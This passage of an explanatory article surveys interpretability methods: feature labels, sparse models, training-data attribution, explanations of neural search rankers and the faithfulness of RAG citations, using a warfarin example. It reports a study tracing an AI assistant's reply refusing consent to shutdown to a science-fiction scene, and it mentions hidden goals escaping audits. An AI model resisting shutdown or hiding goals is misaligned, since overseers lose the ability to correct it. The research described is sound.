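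Feature labels can also be wrong. Someone reads passages on which a feature is active and thinks of a description that fits, so the label is only plausible. Ameisen and colleagues first thought their "6 + 9" feature meant "the sum ends in 5". They discovered the mistake by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so a mistaken label on a "refusal" feature would be much harder to catch.

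The best reply to these criticisms is that features can reveal things nobody was looking for. A probe is better for a developer who already knows what to detect. But Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku had features for candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it", active before it began a line, although they had expected it to choose the rhyme only at the end. When they injected a different planned word into 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This result is about the original model's output, so it holds whether or not another run would find the same features. It doesn't help an auditor rule out a hidden goal, because the goal could lie in the part of the computation that the features miss.

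### Building models that are easier to read

Researchers can also train a model in a way that makes it easier to interpret. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small Transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which a researcher can trace by hand. On simple programming tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the parts of the network that performed the task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with similar training performance.

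Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. They also found it difficult to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by commercial standards. For now, such models are mainly useful for studying how a network might solve a small problem.

Guide Labs, an American start-up, has tried a less drastic design at a larger scale. Its Steerling-8B, from February 2026, has 8 billion parameters and passes its internal representation through a layer of concepts before it predicts each token. Some concepts are labelled in the training data, the model learns others on its own, and a remainder term carries the information that the concepts miss. Each token's score is the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the remainder, so a developer can see how much each concept contributed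 and remove unwanted ones.

Guide Labs says that the model performs comparably to others trained on several times as much text. That comparison mixes the effect of the concept layer with differences in data and training, so it only roughly indicates how much the layer reduces performance. The shares are faithful to the final step because the model adds them up. They don't explain how the earlier layers activated a concept, and a concept's name may still be a poor description of what activates it.

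## Tracing an answer to the training data

Internal analysis might show that features for warfarin and ibuprofen led the model to write "No", but not where the model learned that the combination is dangerous. Training-data attribution is used to find the training documents that made an answer more likely. Checking whether the model used the leaflet in the prompt is a separate task, because the model processes the leaflet while it answers, whereas a training document can affect the answer only through the weights.

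To trace an answer to the training data, researchers mostly use influence functions or text matching. Influence functions estimate how the answer's probability would change if a document had counted for more in training. Text matching searches the corpus for passages that share long runs of words with the answer.

### Giving one document more weight

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N documents, where the loss L(z, θ) on a document z is the negative log-probability of its tokens. Suppose that one document, z_m, counts for slightly more than the others, by an amount ε. The best weights then shift a little, and so does the answer's log-probability, f(θ) = log p(y | x). The influence of z_m is the rate of that change:

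$$I(z_m)=\frac{df}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-\nabla f(\theta)^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_m,\theta)$$

The two gradients describe how the answer and the document respond to small changes in the weights. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. It measures how quickly the loss on the whole corpus rises as the weights move. Adding one more copy of the document corresponds to ε = 1/N.

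In a model with a single weight, raising the weight might increase the answer's log-probability at a rate of 2 and lower the document's loss at a rate of 0.5. If the curvature H is 4, the influence is −2 × ¼ × (−0.5) = 0.25. If H is 1, the influence is 1, because the loss on the rest of the corpus rises more slowly as the weight changes, so the document can shift the weight further.

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, which is too large to store or invert. A common approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, this replaces about 2.6 × 10¹⁴ entries with two matrices of 16 million entries each, plus one correction per weight.

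The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, and H may then have no usable inverse. The standard fix is to add a small constant to the diagonal of an approximate Hessian. The formula then estimates how the finished model would change if it were adjusted slightly to fit the document better while its weights and outputs stayed close to their current values, rather than how it would change if it were retrained with or without the document.

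### From shared words to shared themes

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply influence functions to models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test case, an AI assistant replied that it did not consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but were about subjects like colonial bishops. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer called Hal tries to persuade its crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to death in a desert. Across many test cases, influential passages became more abstract as the models grew.

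No single passage had much influence on an answer. A passage's score is the amount by which an extra copy would raise the answer's log-probability. Scores rarely exceeded 0.1, which corresponds to making the answer about 10% more likely. Surprisingly, a passage had almost no influence unless the phrases related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. A leaflet that mentions bleeding before naming the drugs might therefore score close to zero for the warfarin answer.

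These results have large gaps. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the corpus. Their models were smaller than the assistant that wrote the replies and had gone through only the first stage of training. They checked their scores against the "nudge" just described, not against retraining. Li, Zhao and colleagues later found in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) that influence functions did poorly in most of the settings they tried, partly because a change in the weights need not produce a matching change in behaviour.

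### Passages that state a fact and passages that teach it

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) found in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* that the training passages with the most influence on a factual answer are often not the ones that state the fact. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient of each training passage to about 65,000 numbers, scales it to a standard magnitude so that long passages don't dominate, and compares it with the gradient of the answer. They tested it on 5,415 facts, searching all 365 million passages in the training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model.

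"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" compares TrackStar with BM25, a keyword formula that scores a passage by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. The paper measures influence without retraining by using a tail-patch test, which trains the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and records how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

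| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

TrackStar is better than the keyword search at finding passages that influence the model, but worse at finding passages that contain the fact. The tail-patch test favours TrackStar, because a training step follows the passage's gradient and TrackStar ranks passages by their gradients. The test also measures the effect of adding a passage at the end of training, when the model may already have learned the fact from elsewhere. Still, some of the passages TrackStar found make sense as influences. For a question about a man's native language, it found a passage giving his birthplace as Amsterdam, which would help a model guess Dutch. Others were plainly noise, such as a gaming podcast that ranked first for a question about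 the city where Cadillac was founded.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the same thing with more control. They trained small models twice, once on a full corpus and once without the sentences that mention both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences with only one of the names if that name was fairly rare. For Wikipedia, the full model had learned 261 facts that the reduced model had not, so the removed sentences must have mattered. Yet at most 26% of the ten sentences ranked most influential for each fact mentioned both names. On a second corpus, the highest figure was 35%. With K-FAC, a simpler relative of EK-FAC, 66% of the top ten for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the names.

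Sentences about Paris can make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about cities, so these results aren't necessarily mistakes. The reduced Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts with at least ten supporting sentences fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, partly because the removals made some other questions easier. Models evidently get many such answers right without a sentence that states the fact, although the filter may have missed sentences that used other names.

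### Invented facts with a known source

Invented facts give a cleaner test because they exist nowhere else. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught the model Qwen3.5-4B made-up functions that always return the same value, then tested how well attribution methods could identify the documents that had taught it each function. Each function had between 1 and 50 documents. For a function with 50 documents, a method's score was the share of those 50 that appeared in its top 50.

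With one document per function, a gradient method called TRAK found the right one about 90% of the time, but with 50 per function, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45% with the same increase. When the researchers added documents that imitated the wording of the question but described irrelevant functions, TRAK's score dropped to almost nothing. A real corpus contains both repeated information and similar documents. For example, the warning about warfarin and ibuprofen must appear on many pages, alongside similar warnings about other pairs of drugs.

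Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how the methods score a document. Only a few tokens in it state the fact, and an average over all the tokens dilutes them. The usual loss makes this worse:

$$\nabla(-\log p)=(1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

If the model already gives the crucial token a probability p of 0.99, the gradient of the token's log-probability is only a hundredth of the gradient of its log-odds, because the two differ by a factor of 1 − p. So the better the model has learned a fact, the less credit goes to the words it learned that fact from. Using the log-odds and counting only each document's highest-scoring tokens raised the scores of six methods by 35 to 72 percentage points.

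BM25 did well throughout without using gradients because the made-up function names were distinctive, but other methods beat it on other benchmarks. No method was best across the tasks in DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark described in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026).

### Retraining without the documents

The most direct check is to remove the documents, train the model again and see whether the answer changes. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 points of English grammar, such as the choice between "themselves" and "herself". For each point, they set aside the sentences that directly illustrate it and ranked the rest by influence. They then removed the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the model from the same starting weights with the remaining sentences in the same order.

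Removing the sentences the method chose lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12, and it appeared for all 15 points of grammar in all five sets of models. Removing the closest keyword matches lowered accuracy less. Removing the sentences chosen for a different point of grammar lowered it by a median of only 0.3 points, so the method hadn't just found generally useful sentences. This is good evidence that a high score for a sentence without the pattern can reflect a real influence, at least for large groups of sentences in small models, but it is little evidence about any single sentence.

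Yu and colleagues ran a similar check on FTRACE-TREX, a test that *TRAK* (2023) also used. The test involves training an existing model further on a set of short texts and keeping only the facts that it gets right after this training but not before. When they removed the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and repeated the training, accuracy fell by 30%, or by 46% with both corrections to the scoring. For TRAK, switching to the log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40%.

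Such checks are rare because they require so much computation. Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 GPU hours to train 270 models with only 67 million parameters each. Chang and colleagues used the tail-patch test because retraining even an 8-billion-parameter model for this purpose would have taken too much computation. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) includes retraining from scratch, but for only four test passages.

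Tracing is also difficult because two models whose training differed only in random settings can give different answers, and the effect of one document can easily be smaller than that difference. A common test therefore trains many models on random parts of the data and checks whether the influence scores predict how their outputs differ. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) substantially reduces the computation this test needs by correcting for the noise.

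Even a perfect retraining experiment can mislead if it removes one document at a time. The model can learn the warfarin warning from any of thousands of pages, so deleting one doesn't change the answer, as with the duplicate passages in a prompt.

### Searching trillions of tokens in seconds

Text matching doesn't use gradients. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) applies it to OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data. The corpus for one of these models has 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

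The search is fast because the developers build a suffix array in advance, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Suppose the answer contains "risk of bleeding because". The system finds where this phrase would fall in the list in about 40 steps, and the neighbouring entries might begin with "risk of bleeding and" and "risk of bleeding can". The longest match in the corpus must be with one of these neighbours, so here it is "risk of bleeding".

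OLMoTrace then works as follows:

- It looks up the longest match from every token of the answer onwards, all in parallel, and drops any match that lies inside a longer one. A match can't run on past the end of a sentence.
- It multiplies the corpus frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps those with the lowest products. This favours long matches with unusual words. It keeps one match for every 20 tokens of the answer.
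- It fetches up to ten documents for each match.
- It merges overlapping matches, and extracts that come from the same document.
- It ranks the documents with BM25, using the question and answer as the query, and highlights the matches in the answer.

On 98 conversations with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds. GPT-4o judged 55% of the top five documents relevant.

Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as citations for it. A model may have learned a phrase from thousands of other pages, or from pages that made the same point in different words. Exact matching also misses a source after small changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables in code broke the matches into short fragments, and for all but the shortest extracts OLMoTrace ranked the true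 source first much less often than a rival method.

### What a trace would tell the warfarin user

Suppose the system runs on an open model and answers, "No. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding." OLMoTrace might highlight "raises the risk of bleeding" and list ten pages, some about aspirin or fish oil. The user could open them to check whether a reliable source gives the same warning about her two drugs, but she still wouldn't know why the model gave it. The word "No" is too short and common to trace. If the model copied the sentence from the leaflet in its prompt, the same words could still appear in the training corpus, and OLMoTrace would show the same match.

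An influence ranking could help explain why the model answered "No". If the top documents were pages that answer "no" to questions about many different medicines, a developer would have reason to suspect that the model defaults to caution on such questions. A low score for a page about warfarin would be weaker evidence of this, because scores fall when many pages repeat the same fact.

With a closed model, the user can get neither kind of trace. She can find the warning with a search engine, but she can't tell whether the page was in the training data. The company could run the analysis itself, at some expense. TrackStar's index took up 87 terabytes for a corpus of 160 billion tokens, and at the same rate a corpus the size of OLMo's would need about 2,500 terabytes. Outsiders would then have to trust the company's account of the ranking and of which documents it had searched.

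## Explaining why a search system ranked documents as it did

The warfarin system can base its answer on a leaflet only if the search component ranks that leaflet near the top. Singh (2018), in *EXS*, lists several ways in which explaining a ranking differs from explaining a classifier's label. The output is an order, so people ask why one document came above another. Relevance depends on the query, so the same leaflet can be the best result for one question and useless for another. Queries are also short and vague, so a user may want to know how the ranker interpreted the query. Singh's example is the query "jaguar" returning only pages about the animal.

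Anand, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Information Retrieval*, distinguish explanations by how much of the list they cover:

- A pointwise explanation covers one document: why did leaflet A get this score?
- A pairwise explanation covers two: why is leaflet A above leaflet B?
- A listwise explanation covers the whole list: why are the top ten in this order?

Researchers use the same words for rankers. A pointwise ranker scores each document separately, and a listwise ranker reads several together.

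### Scores that anyone can check

BM25, the keyword formula that served as a comparison for training-data tracing, needs no separate explanation method:

$$\mathrm{BM25}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\mathrm{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f_{t,d}\,(k+1)}{f_{t,d}+k\,\big(1-b+b\,|d|/\ell\big)}$$

Here f is the number of times query word t occurs in document d, |d| is the document's length and ℓ is the average length. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is higher for words that few documents contain. Typical settings are k = 1.2 and b = 0.75.

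Suppose "warfarin" has an IDF of 5 and "ibuprofen" an IDF of 3, and both leaflets are of average length:

| Leaflet | From "warfarin" | From "ibuprofen" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 mentions: 7.86 | 1 mention: 3.00 | 10.86 |
| B | no mentions: 0 | 10 mentions: 5.89 | 5.89 |

Subtracting one row from the other fully explains the difference between the two scores. A leads by about 5 points because it gains 7.9 from "warfarin" and loses 2.9 on "ibuprofen". Readers can also use the formula to check whether the search favours a long leaflet that mentions everything. If A were twice as long with the same mentions, its score would fall to 8.6.

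Neural rankers' scores cannot be split into parts in this way. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into separate lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close their lists are to the query's. A cross-encoder, as *How Different are Pre-trained Transformers for Text Ranking?* (2022) describes it, encodes the query and document together, so any word can change the effect of any other. Language-model rerankers do the same with much larger networks, and some read a batch of documents and write out a ranking. Search systems commonly use BM25 or a dense retriever to fetch candidates and a slower model to rerank them.

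### Turning a ranking into a classification problem

EXS, Singh's system, adapts LIME to pointwise rankers, using 2,000 copies of each document with random words missing. LIME expects a probability, but a ranker's score has no fixed scale, so EXS converts each copy's score into a probability that the copy is relevant. Singh offers three conversions:

- **Top-k.** The probability is 1 if the copy scores higher than the document in position k, and 0 otherwise.
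- **Score.** The probability is the copy's score divided by the top document's score, up to a maximum of 1.
- **Rank.** The probability is 1 − r/k, where r is the position the copy would take, or 0 if it drops out of the top k.

LIME then gives each word a weight. To compare two documents, EXS sets the cut-off at the lower-ranked document's position, so the weights show which words keep the higher-ranked document above it. To show how the ranker interpreted the query, EXS adds up the weights across all the top documents.

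Singh explained how a neural ranker called DRMM ranked news stories for the query "Rail Strikes". The words "unrest" and "walkouts" counted in favour of the top story, and "jimmy" counted against it. The story ranked above another one because of the words "railway" and "union".

The conversions can distort the result. If the top document is far ahead, hardly any deletion pushes it below position k, so nearly every copy gets a probability of 1 and LIME has little to learn from. Dividing by the top score makes no sense for the many rerankers whose scores can be negative. The pairwise version edits only one of the two documents, so in the leaflet example it could show that "warfarin" keeps A ahead, but not that B's ten mentions of ibuprofen narrow the gap.

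### Which features put the list in order

Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, apply Shapley values to the whole list. They measure the agreement between two orders with Kendall's tau:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

where C is the number of document pairs that both lists put in the same order and D the number they put in opposite orders. RankingSHAP hides a set of features in every document at once, ranks the documents again, and uses τ between the new order and the original as the value function v(S). A feature gets a high score if hiding it scrambles the list. With a different value function, the same method can explain the top ten alone or the position of a single document.

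One example is a model that ranks job applicants by skills, experience and grades. It multiplies an applicant's score by 0.1 if she doesn't meet the minimum requirements, so meeting them is usually the most important feature. In one test, every applicant met the requirements, so this feature had no effect on the order. RankingSHAP gave it a score near zero, while ordinary SHAP still ranked it as the most important. Both results are correct, because RankingSHAP explains the order and ordinary SHAP explains each applicant's score separately. Similarly, if all ten leaflets mention warfarin equally often, the word may be essential to every score and irrelevant to the order.

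The model also had a hidden bias that multiplied the scores of graduates of one university by 0.7. When the otherwise strongest applicant had graduated from that university, only RankingSHAP showed the university mattering more than usual. RankingSHAP's developers had built this model themselves and knew what to look for. They also tested the method on two public datasets with 46 and 136 numerical features per document, but based the reference scores on their own definition of importance. That test measures how accurately a method estimates importance under that definition, which puts methods that use another definition at a disadvantage. None of these tests used the words of a text as features.

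RankLIME, an earlier listwise method, adapts LIME to fit the order of the documents. According to *RankSHAP* (2024), it replaces LIME's squared error with a measure of how much two rankings differ.

### Finding a query that makes BM25 agree

Llordes, Ganguly and colleagues (2023), in *Explain like I am BM25*, explain a neural ranking by looking for an equivalent query, a set of words with which BM25 returns nearly the same documents. Write L_k(Q; M) for the top k documents that model M returns for query Q. The equivalent query is

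$$Q^{+}=\arg\max_{Q'}\;\omega\big(L_k(Q';\text{BM25}),\,L_k(Q;\text{neural})\big)$$

where ω measures how similar two lists are. The candidate words come from the neural ranker's own top documents. The search starts from an empty query, adds or removes one word at a time, and continues from whichever query has matched best so far.

Suppose a neural ranker returns leaflets A, B, C and D, in that order, for "is ibuprofen safe with warfarin". Two measures can score BM25's attempts to match it. Jaccard similarity is the number of documents in both lists divided by the number in either. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) gives more weight to the top of the list. It takes the share of documents in common at each depth d, written A_d, and averages these shares with declining weights. Scaled so that identical lists score 1, it is

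$$\mathrm{RBO}=\frac{\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}A_d}{\sum_{d=1}^{k}p^{\,d-1}}$$

With p = 0.9, the results are:

| Query for BM25 | BM25's top four | Shared at depths 1 to 4 | Jaccard | RBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ibuprofen safe warfarin | F, A, G, H | 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| warfarin painkiller bleeding | B, A, D, C | 0, 1, 2/3, 1 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

The new query finds exactly the leaflets the ranker chose but swaps two pairs of neighbours, so Kendall's tau is only 0.33. The query therefore explains the ranker's choice of leaflets better than their order.

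Llordes and colleagues compared BM25's top ten results with those of five neural systems. With the users' original queries, the average Jaccard similarity was between 0.15 and 0.19, or about three documents in common. Equivalent queries raised it to between 0.50 and 0.53, or about seven documents. For a question about durable medical equipment, BM25 with the equivalent query returned the same ten documents as the neural ranker, but the RBO was only 0.21, well below the average of about 0.5 for equivalent queries.

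For a question about the most popular food in Switzerland, one ranker's equivalent query contained the name of a Swiss cheese, "vacherin", and another's contained "appenzel", a shortened form of Appenzeller, also a Swiss cheese. Llordes and colleagues interpret these words as concepts that each ranker considered. The method can't establish this, because it shows only that the words are enough for BM25 to find similar documents, and a different set of words might have done as well. A researcher could test the interpretation by deleting "vacherin" from the documents and checking whether the neural ranker's scores fall.

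### Testing rules and making small edits

Search researchers have long had rules, called axioms, about how a good ranking formula should behave. An axiomatic test edits a document in a way that one rule covers and checks whether the score moves in the right direction. Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, give examples for a query about Quebec:

| Rule | Edit | Expected effect on the score |
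|---|---|---|
| More query words are better | Add "Quebec" to "Quebec is a small city in Canada" | Rises |
| Repetition has diminishing returns | Change "It" to "Quebec" in one sentence, then in another | Rises less the second time |
| Similar words also count | Add "Toronto" | Rises |
| Irrelevant length counts against a document | Add "I love papaya ice-cream at Abby's" | Falls |

The rules can also serve as pairwise explanations, such as "A ranks above B because A contains a rarer query word." Earlier studies found that rankers built on BERT, a Transformer from 2018, break most of the rules. Lu and colleagues think this is because the studies tested each rule alone, while a ranker combines many signals. The edits are also a problem, because a stray "Quebec" at the end of a passage doesn't make the passage more useful. A ranker that ignores the added word may therefore rank passages better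 than one that follows the rule.

A counterfactual explanation finds the smallest edit that produces a desired result, such as moving a document out of the top ten. In the BM25 example, ignoring the slight change in length, the smallest edit that puts A below B deletes three words: either all three mentions of "warfarin", or two of them and "ibuprofen". So even a formula this simple can have two equally small counterfactuals, and a user who saw only one would get an incomplete idea of why A ranked higher.

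The edit can also change the query. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) describes a method by Xu and colleagues that replaces important query words until a lower document overtakes a higher one. A language model suggests the replacements, using the lower document as input. Replacing "warfarin" with "aspirin" might put a leaflet on aspirin first, which would show the user that the drug's name had decided the order. But the method doesn't limit how many words it can replace, so the final query may be about something else entirely.

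Most work on editing documents has a purpose other than explaining rankings. Saha and colleagues mention studies that use small edits to attack neural rankers, but exclude these studies from their survey because they concern robustness. Explanations and attacks are closely related, since an explanation that shows an honest publisher which words lower a page's ranking would also show a spammer.

### What rerankers compute internally

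Lu and colleagues also used their edited documents to study how a small 12-layer cross-encoder computes its scores. They used path patching, a stricter form of activation patching that lets each change reach only one chosen later component. This shows which parts of the network pass information to which others.

Researchers found that the model computes something close to BM25. Thirteen attention heads in the earlier layers compare the query with the document, attending strongly to identical words and weakly to similar ones, so their total attention works as a loose word count. Two middle heads spread information about the rarer query words across the whole query. Four heads near the end collect the counts, and different heads handle words of different rarity. The model stores rarity in its table of token embeddings, where values along the strongest direction had a correlation of −0.71 with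 inverse document frequency (IDF).

Interventions support this account. When the researchers replaced the output of the 13 matching heads with its average, the mean score of documents with an extra query word fell from 5.1 to −4.4. They also edited the stored rarity of a single word, "computer". Making it rarer generally raised the score of a document that read "computer computer computer", although the effect reversed slightly at some settings.

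As a final check, they tried to predict the cross-encoder's scores from these parts alone:

$$\hat{s}=c+\sum_i\big(\alpha_i r_i+\beta_i m_i+\gamma_i r_i m_i\big)$$

where r_i is the stored rarity of query word i and m_i its loose count in the document. They fitted the coefficients separately for each query length. Over 12 datasets, the predictions had a median correlation of 0.84 with the real scores, compared with 0.46 for ordinary BM25.

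The paper also reports that the simplified model achieved 88% of the cross-encoder's ranking quality, measured by nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards putting relevant documents near the top. The correlation is better evidence than this figure, because a version with random features achieved 69% and plain BM25 did slightly better than the cross-encoder on the same lists. The correlation still leaves part of the scores unexplained, and Lu and colleagues didn't examine the network's MLP layers.

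Larger rerankers usually start as general language models, which developers adapt to ranking with LoRA, a technique that trains small additions to the weights. Perlman, Nijasure and Allan (2026), in *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning*, studied RankLLaMA, a reranker with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They undid the attention updates in some layers and kept them in others. Layers 10 to 18 mattered most. Keeping the attention updates only in a group of six layers from this range raised nDCG by more than 0.4, out of a total gain of 0.71 from fine-tuning. (The MLP updates stayed in place throughout.)

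Fine-tuning also made heads in the middle layers attend more to rare words and to links between document and query. Attention to exact word matches mostly decreased, which seems to conflict with the cross-encoder's matching heads. But the decrease is relative to the original Llama model, which may already have matched identical words more than ranking required. Perlman and colleagues call their account correlational because they measured these attention patterns without intervening on them. The ranking test also used only 50 queries, and it was easy because the wrong answers were random documents.

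Other studies of rerankers suggest something similar. *How Relevance Emerges* (2025) fine-tuned three language models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and according to Perlman and colleagues, updating attention helped more than updating the MLPs. They also cite Chowdhury and colleagues, whose probes could read classic signals such as word frequency from the MLPs of fine-tuned rerankers. Reading these signals with a probe doesn't establish that the ranker uses them.

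### Rerankers that write their reasons

A language model can also write a reason for its relevance judgement. Ferraretto, Laitz and colleagues (2023), in *ExaRanker*, had GPT-3.5 write explanations for 30,000 pairs of queries and passages, after telling it whether each passage was relevant. They then trained a small model to output "true" or "false" followed by an explanation. The score comes from the first word alone:

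$$s=\begin{cases}1+p_0 & \text{if the first token is "true"}\\ 1-p_0 & \text{if the first token is "false"}\end{cases}$$

where p₀ is the probability of that token. Like any rationale written after the answer, the explanation can't have influenced the score, and the system normally doesn't write it at all. Training on explanations still helped. With 5,000 relevant training examples, average nDCG on six new datasets was 0.464, compared with 0.438 for a model trained on labels alone. When the researchers put the explanation first, nDCG on their validation set fell from 0.680 to 0.584, perhaps because it is hard to get a reliable score after a long stretch of text.

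Ferraretto and colleagues say that they did not check whether the explanations were correct, and they do not claim to have made the ranker interpretable. The explanations could still be useful, as one of their examples shows. The model rejected a passage about electromagnetic waves for a question about radio waves, and its explanation treated the two as different subjects. A reader who knows that radio waves are electromagnetic can spot the mistake, whether or not it led the model to write "false".

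Some newer rerankers write out their reasoning before they score a document, so the reasoning can affect the ranking. *Rank1* (2025) trained one on more than 600,000 examples of reasoning from DeepSeek's R1. This model is slow. According to *ReasonIR* (2025), its 7-billion-parameter version writes about 300 tokens before each score, or about 30,000 for a typical list of 100 documents.

*Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking* (2025) tested whether a reranker's reasoning improves its ranking. It compared a reasoning reranker with a standard one trained under the same conditions, and with the same reasoning reranker when its reasoning was switched off. Reasoning could make the ranking worse. It made the model better at deciding whether a passage was relevant, but pushed the scores towards the extremes, leaving less room for partly relevant passages. In a search about warfarin and ibuprofen, for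 example, a leaflet about warfarin and aspirin should rank below one about warfarin and ibuprofen but above one about hay fever.

This test measures accuracy, but reasoning that makes a ranking less accurate has still affected it. Other evidence suggests that some of the reasoning text is padding. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) shows a reranker that kept returning to settled decisions, changing the order slightly and then changing it back without finding new evidence. The paper's remedy is to train the model on its own more concise reasoning.

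*Re³Rank* (2026) tests the influence of the reasoning more directly. Its generator writes the reasoning, and a separate scorer uses it to rank the documents. The researchers kept the scorer fixed and replaced the reasoning with other text. The real reasoning improved results by 1.43 points over the question alone, and by 1.13 points over the question repeated to the same length, 881 tokens on average. So the content of the reasoning affects the ranking, though a small part of the benefit comes from length. Keywords or copied extracts recovered only part of the gain.

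An average over many rankings doesn't show whether the sentence about the user's leaflet explains its position. Researchers could test this more strictly by changing that sentence, for instance from "this leaflet names both drugs" to "this leaflet names only ibuprofen", and checking whether the leaflet moves down. They could also add an irrelevant cue, such as a famous publisher's name, and check whether the reasoning mentions the cue when the ranking changes, as in the hint experiments on chain of thought.

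### No agreed test and few users

Researchers have no standard way to compare these explanations. In 2022, Anand and colleagues wrote that a surprising number of papers claimed interpretability based on a few examples. In the 2026 revision of their survey, Saha and colleagues call the lack of an agreed evaluation framework arguably the biggest issue in the field.

Pandian, Ganguly and MacAvaney (2024) propose one such test in *Evaluating the Explainability of Neural Rankers*. The test finds the most important sentence in each top passage by deleting parts of the text, shows the ranker only those sentences, and measures how well the new order agrees with the old one. With the top ten passages, the best ranker by nDCG, MonoElectra, scored 0.42 for agreement, while the less accurate ColBERT scored 0.45. Pandian and colleagues conclude that the most effective systems aren't necessarily the most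 explainable. With the top 50, however, MonoElectra came first on both nDCG and agreement. A low agreement score is ambiguous, because the deletion method may have picked the wrong sentence, or the ranker may need the whole passage.

Participants at the 2025 workshop on explainability in search also wanted common definitions and shared evaluation, according to Heuss and colleagues. They suggested a taxonomy stating who each explanation is for and which step of the search it covers, and a shared task for comparing research groups' methods. They noted that working search systems rarely include explanations, and that people don't seem to use them much when they are available. The reasons they discussed included a lack of tools, novelty that wears off, and explanations that give users nothing to act on. They still saw a need for explanations in high-stakes searches and when results surprise the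 user, and thought audits under the EU's AI Act might increase demand.

The organisers scheduled a second workshop, WExIR (2026), for 24 July 2026, with the theme "Explainability Beyond the Classical IR Pipeline" (IR is information retrieval). They planned to produce a research roadmap and a proposal for a special journal issue.

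## Whether cited documents support the answer and were used for it

Once the search component has ranked the leaflets, the language model reads the top few, writes an answer and cites its sources. Suppose it writes "Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding" and adds a marker for leaflet 2. The marker suggests that leaflet 2 contains the warning and that the model took the warning from it. The user can open the leaflet to check whether the warning is there, but she can't tell from this where the model got it.

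### From the query to the cited sentence

A RAG system produces a cited sentence in roughly five steps, and a fault in any of them can spoil the citation.

- **Query.** The system turns the user's message into a search query. If it misreads the photograph and searches only for "ibuprofen", the leaflet on warfarin may never reach the model.
- **Retrieval.** Developers usually cut documents into short passages in advance, often of about 100 tokens, and the system searches those. A cut can separate "do not take with ibuprofen" from the name of the drug the warning is about.
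- **Prompt.** The system numbers the best few passages, puts them in the prompt with the question and tells the model to cite them by number. Any passage it leaves out is one the model can't cite.
- **Answer.** The model writes the sentences and the markers. It may make a claim that no passage contains, attach the wrong number, or use a passage without citing it.
- **Link.** Software turns the marker into a web address. In some systems the model writes the address itself and can invent one. A real page may also have moved or changed by the time the user clicks.

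The model predicts a citation marker like any other token. The cited passage could have influenced the sentence, but a marker at the end of the sentence can't have, just as a rationale can't influence an answer that is already complete.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) describes systems that write the whole answer first and then search for documents to support it. These citations are unfaithful by design, because the model didn't use the documents to write the answer. A model that writes its citations along with the answer may cite the documents it used, but nothing guarantees that it does.

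### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat and colleagues explain the difference with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" The model answers "Berlin". Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 is about Berlin's nightlife. The citation could have come about in three ways:

- The model takes the answer from document 1 and cites it. The citation is correct and faithful.
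- The model remembers the answer from training, notices that document 1 agrees, and cites it. The citation is correct but unfaithful.
- The model remembers the answer and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there. The citation is neither correct nor faithful.
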